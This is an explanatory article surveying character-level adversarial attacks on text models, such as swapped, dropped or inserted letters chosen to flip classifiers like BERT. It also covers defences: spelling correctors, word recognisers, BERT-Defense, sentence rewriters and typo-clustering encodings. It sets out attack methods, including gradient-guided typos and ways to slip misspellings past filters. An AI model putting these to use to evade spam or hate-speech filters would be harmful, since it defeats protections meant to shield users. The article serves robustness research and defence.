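# Correcting misspelled input before a text model, or training the model on noise

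## What do character attacks do to a text model, and where can a defence act?

Spam filters, hate-speech detectors, search engines and chatbots all rely on text models, which are programs that take written language as input and return a label, an answer or more text. These models learn mostly from correctly spelled text, and a misspelling that a person would overlook can change their output. Some misspellings are typing mistakes, but in a character attack someone deliberately changes a few characters so that the model errs and a human reader still understands. For example, *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes spammers who misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message legible.

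Pruthi and colleagues further trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. It classified 90.3% of the unaltered sentences correctly. After one character edit per sentence, chosen to mislead the model, its accuracy fell to 45.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Defences fall into two broad families. One adds a front end, a component that rewrites or re-encodes the text before the main model reads it. The other trains the main model on misspelled text, using either random typos (noise augmentation) or typos chosen to mislead the current model (adversarial training).

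### How one letter changes the input

For most text models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token and computes with those numbers rather than directly with the letters. Frequent words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer strings into pieces called subwords.

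Changing the r in "nature" to an e produces "natuee", which is not in BERT's vocabulary. The tokenizer therefore splits it by repeatedly removing the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the remaining string. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that this produces "nat", "ue" and "e", three fragments unrelated to nature. A word-level model, whose vocabulary holds only whole words, would replace "natuee" with a single marker for unknown words. A character-level model would still receive six letters, with only one changed.

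Newer tokenizers do much the same with different cuts. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, followed the word "doctor" when its last two letters change places:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | doctor | doc, tro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

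Splitting words into fragments explains part of the harm, but an intact wrong word can do as much. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally do better on inputs in which the tokenizer splits no ordinary word, though inputs with rare words may be harder for other reasons. In a more controlled comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data and starting weights but different tokenizers, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions with and without errors. The models lost 15% of their accuracy on average to English typos. ByT5, which has no whole-word tokens to break, lost 17%, although it lost less than the average across all the typing and scanning errors in five languages (18% against 22%). Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen models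 fail, even though both words are ordinary tokens.

Further training also affects how well a model handles text that the tokenizer has split into single characters. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models with only their initial training produced incoherent output from such text, while models further trained to follow instructions coped much better. The text was spelled correctly, though, so these results don't show whether the models would tolerate misspellings.

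### Why subwords give an attacker more to work with

Pruthi and colleagues found that typos hurt subword and character models more than word-level ones, even though subword and character models can use whatever remains of a damaged word. One chosen edit per sentence cut the accuracy of their word-level classifier from 79.2% to 58.6%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. Their character-level classifier fell from 70.3% to 32.6%, and BERT, which uses subwords, lost about half of its correct answers.

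Pruthi and colleagues argue that an attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try against a word-level model than against a subword or character model. An attacker can misspell "beautiful" in hundreds of ways, but nearly all of them reach a word-level model as the same unknown-word marker, so the attacker can do little more than delete the word. A subword or character model receives a different input for almost every misspelling, so the attacker can try them one after another until one works. Pruthi and colleagues call the share of edits that arrive as distinct inputs the sensitivity of a system. They measured it by placing a word recogniser, which guesses the intended word, in front of the classifier. The recogniser passed on unchanged any word it could not identify. For inserted letters, the sensitivity was 0.8% with a word-level classifier and 19.2% with one that worked on subwords or characters.

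### Edits and edit distance

Pruthi and colleagues allow four kinds of edit, which later work has largely kept. Applied to "beautiful", they look like this:

- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters: "beuatiful".
- **Drop** removes a letter: "beutiful".
- **Add** inserts one: "beauttiful".
- **Keyboard** replaces a letter with one beside it on the keyboard: "beauriful".

The usual measure of how far an attacker has gone is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo", in the examples that Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) give in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*. Writing $S_1$ for the first character of a string and $S_{2:}$ for the rest, the distance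 follows from a recursion:

$$d(S,S')=\begin{cases}|S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty}\\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty}\\ d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1=S'_1\\ 1+\min\{d(S_{2:},S'),\; d(S,S'_{2:}),\; d(S_{2:},S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The three terms in the last line stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. Swapping two adjacent characters counts as two edits under this definition. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) counts it as one, so the meaning of "one edit" varies slightly between papers.

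The number of possible attacks grows quickly with each edit allowed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive a bound showing that, with a 26-letter alphabet, a 50-character sentence has at most 2,727 variants one edit away. For two edits, the bound exceeds seven million.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and read the output. Gradients make it easy to find the word that affects the error most. *Adv-BERT* (2020) used gradients to attack a BERT sentiment classifier that scored 92.9% on clean text. A typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered the score to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a typo in a random word and 91.7% for one in the word with the smallest gradient. Accuracy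 on random typos can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy under a deliberate attack.

Attacks differ in whether the attacker takes the defence into account, as well as in their access to the model. Suppose someone searches for typos that fool an undefended classifier, then submits them to the same classifier behind a spelling corrector. The corrector may repair most of them, but that shows only that it stops typos chosen to fool the classifier alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or searches for inputs that fool the whole defended system, including the corrector.

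### The inner-letter constraints

Most of the early comparisons restrict the attacker further. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five rules:

- The first letter of a word stays as it is.
- The last letter stays too.
- Words of fewer than four characters are off limits.
- Only lowercase English letters may change.
- No word receives more than one edit.

These inner-letter constraints forbid "doctro" and permit "dcotor". Papers vary them somewhat. Pruthi and colleagues also exempt very common words such as "the" from attack, whereas Jones and colleagues let the attacker turn "the" into "thae".

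The rules come from psychology. A jumbled text that circulated online claims that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of letters inside a word does not matter. Rayner, White and Liversedge (2008) call the claim a hoax, since nobody at Cambridge had done such research. Davis and Norris, psychologists at Cambridge, traced the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham, which found that randomising the middle letters of words had little effect on readers. However, Rayner and colleagues report that transposed letters generally slow reading. Davis puts the slowdown at 11%, less than when letters are replaced or outer letters are reordered.

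Two other papers report similar results. *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* presents a model of how the brain represents strings of letters, in which OFRGET is further from FORGET than FOGRET is. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) put people in a simulated car and asked whether the inscriptions on road signs were real words. People found it harder to reject "Hihgway", which transposes two letters, than "Hifpway", which replaces them.

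This evidence is strongest for inner swaps, weaker for keyboard edits, which replace letters, and does not directly cover insertions. Pruthi and colleagues did test their attacks on human readers. Of 50 reviews that the classifier got wrong because of an attack, 48 kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

A real attacker may not follow these constraints. They protect the meaning of every word, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that a sentence can often keep its meaning when one word is lost. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) observes that how noticeable an edit is allowed to be also depends on the setting, because errors that pass in a small child's homework look odd in an academic paper. Defences that do well under the constraints can fail badly against an attacker who ignores them.

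### Four ways to keep score

Let $f$ be the whole system, including the defence, tested on $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$. Let $B(x_i)$ be the set of all versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may produce, including $x_i$ itself, and let $a(x_i)$ be the version that a particular attack outputs. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The three accuracies below follow the definitions of Jones and colleagues.

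$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{attack accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i))=y_i]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i}\min_{x'\in B(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(a(x_i))\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\}}$$

The minimum in the third formula means an example counts only if the system answers correctly on every permitted version. An attack tries some versions and may miss one that causes an error, so attack accuracy is always at least as high as robust accuracy.

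The number of errors an attack finds can vary widely with how thoroughly the attacker searches. Suppose a sentiment model labels nine of ten sentences correctly. One attacker tries twenty random typos on each sentence and makes the model mislabel two of those nine. A second attacker tries every possible single edit and makes it mislabel five. Someone with unlimited time checks every permitted combination of edits and finds one that causes an error for seven.

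| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Attack accuracy, random typos | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Attack success rate, random typos | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Attack accuracy, every single edit | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Attack success rate, every single edit | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Robust accuracy | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The success rate can also mislead, because it ignores sentences that the model got wrong before the attack. Suppose a worse model labels six sentences correctly and random typos make it mislabel one of them. The success rate is 17%, which looks better than the first model's 22%, but the worse model gets only five sentences right under attack, while the first gets seven. If the attacker skips sentences the model already gets wrong, the success rate is 1 minus attack accuracy divided by clean accuracy. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, so the success rate is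 49% by this formula.

Defenders want to know a system's robust accuracy, but for most systems nobody can compute it because there are too many permitted misspellings to check. Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 permitted versions of "the movie was miserable" when each word may take one inner edit. For movie-review sentences, the average is about $10^{97}$. Researchers therefore report attack accuracy, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy, or prove a lower limit, called certified accuracy. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) proves a lower limit, with $B(x)$ as the set of all strings within edit distance $k$ of the original.

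### Where a defence can act

Abad Rocamora and colleagues write a text model as $f(S)=h(G(S)\,T)$, where the tokenizer $G$ turns the string $S$ into tokens, the table $T$ supplies an embedding for each token, and the network $h$ computes the answer. A defence can act at four places in this chain.

A defence can rewrite the text before the tokenizer runs, as a spelling corrector does. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) calls this the double-step approach and notes that many industrial systems use it. Word recognisers also work this way, including semi-character recognisers, which ignore the order of a word's inner letters.

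A defence can also replace each word with a code from a fixed map, called a robust encoding. The map gives the same code to words that share typos, so most typos do not change the model's input. The encoding does not recover the intended word.

A defence can also act at the embedding table. Some researchers have trained embeddings that place a misspelling close to the correct word, though Jones and colleagues say this work dealt with common typos, not the worst ones an attacker could find.

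Finally, a defence can leave the chain as it is and change the weights, by training on misspelled examples.

The comparison between the two families is then one between two compositions. Let $W$ be the front end, $\theta$ the weights that a model learns from ordinary text, and $\theta'$ the weights that the same architecture learns when its training set also contains misspellings:

$$\text{front end: } f_{\theta}(W(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{noise training: } f_{\theta'}(x)$$

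For a robust encoding, $W$ is the encoding map and the model learns its weights from encoded text.

If $W$ produces the same output for a misspelled sentence as for the original, any model behind it will give the same answer to both. If $W$ picks the wrong word, the model receives a correctly spelled sentence with a different meaning, and nothing in its input marks the error. A noise-trained model receives every character the attacker left intact, but it must learn from its training examples that "beuatiful" and "beautiful" call for the same answer, and it may not learn this for words missing from those examples.

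## How does a word-recognition front end repair misspelled words?

The oldest front ends are ordinary spell checkers. A simple one looks up each word in a dictionary and, if the word is missing, lists dictionary words with a similar spelling. Several of these are often equally close, so the program needs a way to rank them. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, and a group at IBM began to rank them by probability at about the same time. *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) describes one such program, CORRECT, which ranks the possible corrections for words that the Unix checker SPELL rejects.

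### Ranking corrections by probability

The noisy-channel method treats a misspelling as a correct word that something garbled on its way to the keyboard. Brill and Moore, at Microsoft Research, describe it as two models. The source model $P(w)$ gives the probability that a person chooses the word $w$, and the channel model $P(x\mid w)$ gives the probability that someone who meant $w$ produces the string $x$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable intended word among the candidates $C$ is

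$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w\in C}\; P(x\mid w)\,P(w).$$

In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the misspelling "acress". They estimate $P(w)$ from word counts in a corpus of 404 million words, and $P(x\mid w)$ from counts of typing errors, such as how often people leave out a t after a c.

| Candidate | $P(\text{acress}\mid w)$, per million | $P(w)$, per million | Product, per billion |
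|---|---|---|---|
| across | 9.3 | 299 | 2.8 |
| actress | 117 | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| acres | 32.1 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| access | 0.209 | 91.6 | 0.019 |
| caress | 1.64 | 1.70 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 1.44 | 0.544 | 0.00078 |

"Across" ranks narrowly ahead of "actress" as the correction for "acress" because it is about thirteen times as common. But the misspelling appeared in the phrase "versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". Jurafsky and Martin use this context by replacing the plain word frequency with the probability of the word between its two neighbours. "Versatile actress whose" is over a hundred times as probable as "versatile across whose". Combined with the typing probabilities, this puts "actress" ahead by a factor of about 2,000.

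A dictionary lookup cannot flag a misspelling that happens to be another word, and Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which such cases make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. A checker can look for them by considering a replacement for every word in the sentence, including words in the dictionary. It then tends to overcorrect, replacing rare words and names with common ones. Careful systems therefore make a change only when the best candidate beats the typed word by a set margin:

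$$\log P(w\mid x)-\log P(x\mid x)>\theta .$$

A higher $\theta$ leaves more correct words unchanged, but also more typos. Some words have no single correct spelling, as Sperduti and Moreo note of "labor" and "labour".

The method is also weak as a defence because its channel model describes the mistakes people make by accident. An attacker can choose edits that people rarely make, so the model gives the intended word a low score.

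### Ignoring the order of the inner letters

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, trained a neural network to predict the intended word directly. Their semi-character network receives three pieces of information about each word: its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between. It does not receive the order of the inner letters. For the $n$-th word in a sentence, the input is

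$$x_n=\begin{bmatrix} b_n\\ i_n\\ e_n\end{bmatrix},$$

where $b_n$ and $e_n$ each contain a single 1 that marks the first or last character, and $i_n$ holds the counts. With an alphabet of 76 characters, each word becomes a list of 228 numbers. Here are the inputs for "beautiful" and four misspellings of it:

| Typed word | First | Inner letters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
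| beuatiful (swap) | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beutiful (drop) | b | e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beauttiful (add) | b | a, e, f, i, t, t, u, u | l |
| beauriful (keyboard) | b | a, e, f, i, r, u, u | l |

The network receives the same input for "beuatiful" as for "beautiful", so swapping inner letters cannot change its output. The other edits change one or two letter counts, and the network has to learn to tolerate them.

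The words go in order through an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier words. At each position, the output layer turns the LSTM's state $h_n$ into a probability for every word $w$ in a fixed vocabulary $V$, using a list of learned weights $u_w$ for each word:

$$P(y_n=w)=\frac{\exp(u_w\cdot h_n)}{\sum_{v\in V}\exp(u_v\cdot h_n)} .$$

The most probable word becomes the output for that position. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran their LSTM from left to right only. Pruthi and colleagues made it bidirectional, adding a right-to-left pass so that words on both sides can influence each prediction.

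Training the recogniser requires only correct text. A program corrupts the words at random, and training adjusts the recogniser's weights until it assigns high probability to the original words. Since no one has to label the sentences, the recogniser can learn from much more text than the classifier. A single recogniser can also serve several classifiers.

In tests on news text, Sakaguchi and colleagues damaged every word of more than three letters. Their network restored 99.0% of words with jumbled inner letters, 96.7% with an inserted letter and 85.7% with a deleted one. Enchant, a free spell checker, restored 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0% respectively. The network had an advantage because it had trained on these kinds of damage. Pruthi and colleagues also object that the test covered only words in the network's 10,000-word vocabulary.

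Deletions were the hardest to repair because they remove information. For example, "mss" could have been "mess", "mass" or "miss". The fixed outer letters can also cause errors. The network turned "rscheearch" into "research" when the intended word was "researcher", probably because the typed string ended in h. Apart from mistakes with capital letters, most errors on jumbled words involved anagrams such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial". The network receives the same input for both words in a pair, even when the writer spelled the word correctly, so it has to use context to choose between them.

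### Three ways to handle an unknown word

A recogniser with a fixed vocabulary needs some output for words outside it, which are common in practice. Pruthi and colleagues trained their recogniser on 8,544 movie reviews that contained over 16,000 different words, but capped its vocabulary at 10,000. In their test reviews, 5.25% of the words never appeared in the training reviews. When the recogniser cannot identify a word, it outputs an unknown-word marker, and a backoff rule then determines what the main model receives.

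Suppose the recogniser fails on "dwnbeat" in a review that praises a film's "dwnbeat darkness". Pruthi and colleagues tested three backoffs:

- Pass-through leaves the word as typed, so the main model receives "dwnbeat".
- The neutral backoff replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background backoff asks a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other movie reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. This one may recover "downbeat".

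To compare them, Pruthi and colleagues put one random typo in every word of at least four letters, except very common ones. They then measured the word error rate, the percentage of output words that differ from the original. Their benchmark was After the Deadline, a context-aware spell checker and the best freely available one they found.

| Corrector | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
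| After the Deadline | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Recogniser, background model | 5.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

The background backoff removed about a third of the errors that remained with pass-through on mixed typos. Most of the gain came from words that the smaller recogniser had never learned. The larger recogniser alone had an error rate of 8.7%, which was worse than the pair's. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of words in the reviews it was trained on. After the Deadline still had the lowest error rate on keyboard typos.

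### Sensitivity

Word error rates count mistakes under random typos, whereas sensitivity is the share of an attacker's edits that reach the main model as distinct inputs. Let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the versions of a sentence $s$ that one type of edit allows, let $W$ be the recogniser with its backoff, and let $V$ turn the resulting text into the main model's input. Pruthi and colleagues define

$$\text{sensitivity}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#\text{ distinct values among } V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right].$$

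In their measurements, they altered one randomly chosen word per sentence in every way the edit type allowed.

For example, "beautiful" has seven inner letters, so there are six ways to swap two neighbouring ones. If the word is in the recogniser's vocabulary, all six misspellings lead to the same output, and the sensitivity is 1/6, or 17%. If it is not, a subword model under pass-through may receive six different strings, which makes the sensitivity 6/6, or 100%. The sensitivity is still 1/6 if a word-level model replaces all six with its unknown-word marker, or if the neutral backoff replaces them with "a".

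A low value does not mean that the correction is right. A front end that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity and would destroy the text. A useful recogniser also needs a low error rate, and in these tests the backoff with the fewest errors did not have the lowest sensitivity:

| Backoff | Word error rate, % | Sensitivity with a word-level classifier, % | Sensitivity with a subword or character classifier, % |
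|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 11.3 | 30.3 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 13.1 | 14.7 |

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

With mixed single edits, BERT's accuracy under attack was 75.0% behind the neutral backoff and 73.0% behind the more accurate background model. This may be because the background model can turn different misspellings of the same word into different wrong words, as in the table above. Each wrong word can affect the classifier differently, and the attacker needs only one that changes the answer. The neutral backoff replaces every unrecognised word with the same uninformative word, although this also erases correctly spelled names outside the recogniser's vocabulary.

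The error rate also weights every word equally. Misreading "film" counts as much as misreading "dreadful", though only the second is likely to change a review's predicted sentiment. An attacker can concentrate on words like "dreadful".

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity mattered more than error rate among their backoffs, partly because all the error rates were fairly low. But they compared only a few variants, and the gap of two percentage points is small. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that choosing a corrector by error rate alone can lead to the wrong choice.

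### Comparing sensitivity across edit types

Sensitivity is useful for comparing backoffs under the same type of edit, but not for comparing one type of edit with another. At least one distinct input always reaches the text model, so the minimum sensitivity is one divided by the number of possible edits. For "beautiful", that minimum is 17% for inner swaps, of which there are 6, and 0.5% for inner insertions, of which there are 208 (26 letters in each of 8 gaps).

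With the neutral backoff, Pruthi and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions. Lower sensitivity is better, but the swap figure is already at its minimum because every inner swap gives the semi-character network the same input.

Multiplying the sensitivity by the number of possible edits gives a better idea of how many distinct inputs an attacker can feed the classifier. With pass-through in front of a subword classifier, the sensitivity is 39.6% for swaps and 19.2% for insertions. For a word like "beautiful", that would mean about 2 distinct inputs from swaps and about 40 from insertions. These estimates are rough because the reported sensitivities average over words of different lengths, but they fit the attack results, in which insertions did the most damage and swaps the least.

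### Correctors that make more use of context

In *NeuSpell*, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) collected ten spelling correctors, including the semi-character network, in one toolkit. They wanted to make better use of context. Many free checkers, they note, cannot correct "thaught" to "taught" in "Who thaught you calculus?" and to "thought" in "I never thaught I would be awarded the fellowship".

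The main test used nearly 70,000 real misspellings, mostly from English learners' essays. The dictionary-based checker Aspell corrected 48.7% of them, and JamSpell, which uses short word sequences, corrected 68.9%. The semi-character network corrected 76.7%, and adding word representations from ELMo, a pre-trained language model, raised this to 79.8%.

The choice of training errors made a larger difference. In a separate comparison, the plain semi-character network corrected 64.2% of the misspellings after training on random typos and 76.0% after training on errors modelled on lists of real misspellings and search-engine logs.

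A corrector can fix a high share of misspellings and still damage other words. BERT, used as a corrector, fixed 79.1% of the misspellings, well above JamSpell's rate, but only 93.4% of all the words in its output were right, compared with 97.2% for JamSpell. BERT must therefore have changed many more correct words than JamSpell did.

Jayanthi and colleagues also tested the ELMo version as a defence against the attacks of Pruthi and colleagues. It usually did slightly better than the original recogniser with pass-through, the backoff that NeuSpell uses. In front of a character-level classifier, however, the two scored almost the same under one edit, at 51.5% and 51.6%. Changing the backoff helped more in that case, as Pruthi and colleagues had reached 55.2% by switching the original recogniser to the neutral backoff.

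### BERT-Defense

All these recognisers learn from examples of misspellings, so they can fail on unfamiliar kinds. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, built a corrector that needs no training on misspellings. It combines edit distance with BERT's ability to predict a hidden word from the words around it.

The method starts by comparing each typed string $\tilde w$ with the entries $w$ in BERT's vocabulary and turning the edit distances $d$ into probabilities, so that closer entries receive higher ones:

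$$P(w\mid\tilde w)=\frac{\exp(-d(\tilde w,w))}{\sum_{v}\exp(-d(\tilde w,v))} .$$

It then hides one position in the sentence and uses BERT to calculate how well each vocabulary entry fits there. The other positions may be misspelled too, so BERT receives a weighted average of the embeddings of their likely corrections. The method multiplies the two probabilities,

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\text{context})\propto P(w\mid\tilde w)\;P(w\mid\text{context}),$$

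and moves on to another position, repeating the process for twice as many steps as the sentence has tokens. If the spaces are also in doubt, as in "Aman isdriving", the method keeps several ways of dividing the text and uses GPT, an early OpenAI language model, to help choose among them.

One test sentence was "A man ix riding ;n s voat." Edit distance alone cannot distinguish "boat" from "coat" or "goat", since each is one letter away from "voat", but only "boat" fits the rest of the sentence well. BERT-Defense produced "a man is riding in a boat", which is nearly right (the original had "on"). Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser produced "a man imax riding on s voat".

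Keller and colleagues tested the method on visual attacks, which replace letters with similar-looking characters, and on phonetic attacks, which respell words by sound ("Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar"). They also made a version for known attacks, with smaller penalties for edits such as replacing a letter with a look-alike. The scores below are MoverScores, which use BERT to compare meaning and are higher when the restored sentence is closer to the original.

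| Corrector | Visual attack | Phonetic attack, mild | Phonetic attack, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense, general version | 0.696 | 0.569 | 0.314 |
| BERT-Defense, version for known attacks | 0.830 | 0.587 | 0.341 |
| Pyspellchecker (edit distance and word frequency) | 0.387 | 0.397 | 0.194 |
| Recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 0.257 | 0.302 | 0.152 |

BERT-Defense did best on both kinds of attack, though every corrector struggled with severe phonetic respelling. Keller and colleagues asked 27 crowd workers to restore sentences. The version of BERT-Defense for known attacks matched the workers overall, but the workers did better on phonetic attacks.

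When BERT-Defense fails, it often produces a fluent sentence with a different meaning. It restored "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" as "two large dogs rolling in the grass", but the dogs in the original were running. It turned a badly garbled headline about China giving US regulators access into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". Pyspellchecker tends to leave visible nonsense in such cases. On the mild phonetic attack, its output averaged 8.3 letter edits from the original, slightly closer than the 8.8 for the general version of BERT-Defense.

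These attacks altered characters at random rather than searching for edits that fool a particular model, and the experiment scored the restored text, not a classifier's answers on that text. It therefore shows that BERT-Defense can repair a wider range of misspellings, but not how well it would stop a determined attacker. BERT-Defense is also much slower, taking about 8 seconds per sentence on the researchers' computer, compared with 0.1 seconds for the recogniser.

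### Rewriting the whole sentence

A front end can also generate a new sentence instead of predicting one word per position. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) built ATINTER by training T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to undo attacks before the text reaches a classifier.

Its training data came from TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "thin" with "lean", until the classifier errs. If the attack changes a sentence $x$ in $k$ steps, producing $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_k$, the rewriter $T$ learns to satisfy

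$$T(\hat x_i)=x \text{ for every } i, \qquad T(x)=x .$$

The intermediate steps teach it to repair partly altered sentences, and the unaltered examples teach it to leave clean text alone.

ATINTER had no misspellings of this kind in its training data, but it still gave some protection against DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 81.4% to 74.7% on short movie-review sentences and from 61.1% to 50.3% on news articles. The gain on movie reviews was much larger against TextFooler itself, whose success rate fell from 95.2% to 76.0%. Clean accuracy on the movie reviews barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.0%.

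Larger rewriters did better on average across five attacks, but most of those attacks replace whole words, so the trend may not hold for misspellings. Running the extra model also takes time. A prediction with ATINTER took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains part of the classifier. Gupta and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, but they did not test this.

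### Correctors built on newer language models

Newer language models can correct spelling with little extra training. *LMSpell* (Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues, 2025) compared such correctors in nine languages and introduced a toolkit to replace NeuSpell, which the paper describes as "nearly deprecated". After training on 5,000 sentences, Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, beat Aspell in every language where both could be tested, and beat JamSpell in all but Bulgarian.

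More training data improved spelling correction in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Gemma 3 270M's F0.5 score rose from 58.4 to 78.6 when the training set grew from 5,000 to about 511,000 sentences. The larger Gemma 2 9B scored 82.9, and JamSpell scored 67.2. F0.5 penalises a wrong change more than a missed misspelling.

Language models can also change too much or add text that wasn't in the input. LMSpell includes a scoring method that accounts for such additions. In grammar correction, *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) found that asking a language model to avoid unnecessary changes when revising earlier corrections made the results worse. Its method lets a language model overcorrect on purpose, then removes the excess changes.

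Existing correctors are poorly suited to some typos. Typing a Korean syllable usually takes several keystrokes, so a typo can change one letter inside a syllable block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grammar correctors are not built for such errors and may change a sentence's meaning. It proposes prompting the main language model to watch for typos instead of adding a corrector.

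Even a corrector that repairs most words may not improve the final answers. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a dictionary corrector in front of four openly available language models, using maths problems and yes-or-no questions with typos in 10% of the words. The corrector replaced each suspicious word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, and it restored 67.0% of the misspelled words. But it did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it significantly reduced accuracy in one. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The corrector also ignored context, so the result is weak evidence about correctors built on language models.

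## How do typo-clustering encodings work, and what can they guarantee?

A spelling corrector has to choose which word the writer meant. Jones and colleagues designed robust encodings (RobEn) to avoid that choice. Their front end sorts the vocabulary into clusters of words that typos can make look alike, and the main model receives only each word's cluster. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", but if both words are in the same cluster, the model receives the same input either way.

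But the model can no longer distinguish "at" from "aunt", even when the writer spells them correctly. Jones and colleagues therefore look for clusters that balance stability, which is high when typos rarely change the encoding, with fidelity, which is high when the encoding still distinguishes the words that matter.

### Building the clusters

The vocabulary contains 100,000 frequent words from a large corpus of American English. For each word $w$, $B(w)$ is the set of strings that the attacker can reach with at most one inner edit, including $w$ itself.

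Jones and colleagues draw a graph with a point for every word and an edge between any two words that share a typo. They illustrate it with "at", "abet", "aunt", "about" and "abrupt". Checking the pairs by hand gives five edges:

| Pair | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, abet | aet |
| at, aunt | aut |
| abet, aunt | auet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

The other five pairs have no single-edit typo in common. For example, one edit to "at" produces a string of at most three letters, while one edit to "about" leaves at least four.

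The simplest clusters are the graph's connected components, which group two words whenever a path of edges joins them. All five words fall into one cluster, including "at" and "about", which share no typo but are linked through "abet".

The front end encodes each string in a sentence separately, using three rules:

- A vocabulary word gets the code of its cluster.
- Any other string that could be a typo of a vocabulary word gets the code of the most frequent such word.
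- A string that fits neither rule gets a special code for unknown tokens.

With connected components, no permitted typo can change the code of a vocabulary word. If an attacker turns $w$ into a string outside the vocabulary, the second rule may assign that string to a more frequent word $w'$, but $w$ and $w'$ share the typo, so they are in the same cluster. If the typo is itself a vocabulary word, as when "form" becomes "from", an edge joins the two words directly.

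Jones and colleagues use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code, so "aunt" might reach BERT as "at". The codes could be arbitrary symbols, but words let BERT use what it has already learned about English. The encoding replaces unknown tokens with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. BERT then trains on the encoded text in the usual way. Since the clusters do not depend on the task, the same encoding served all six classification tasks in the experiments.

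### Trading stability against fidelity

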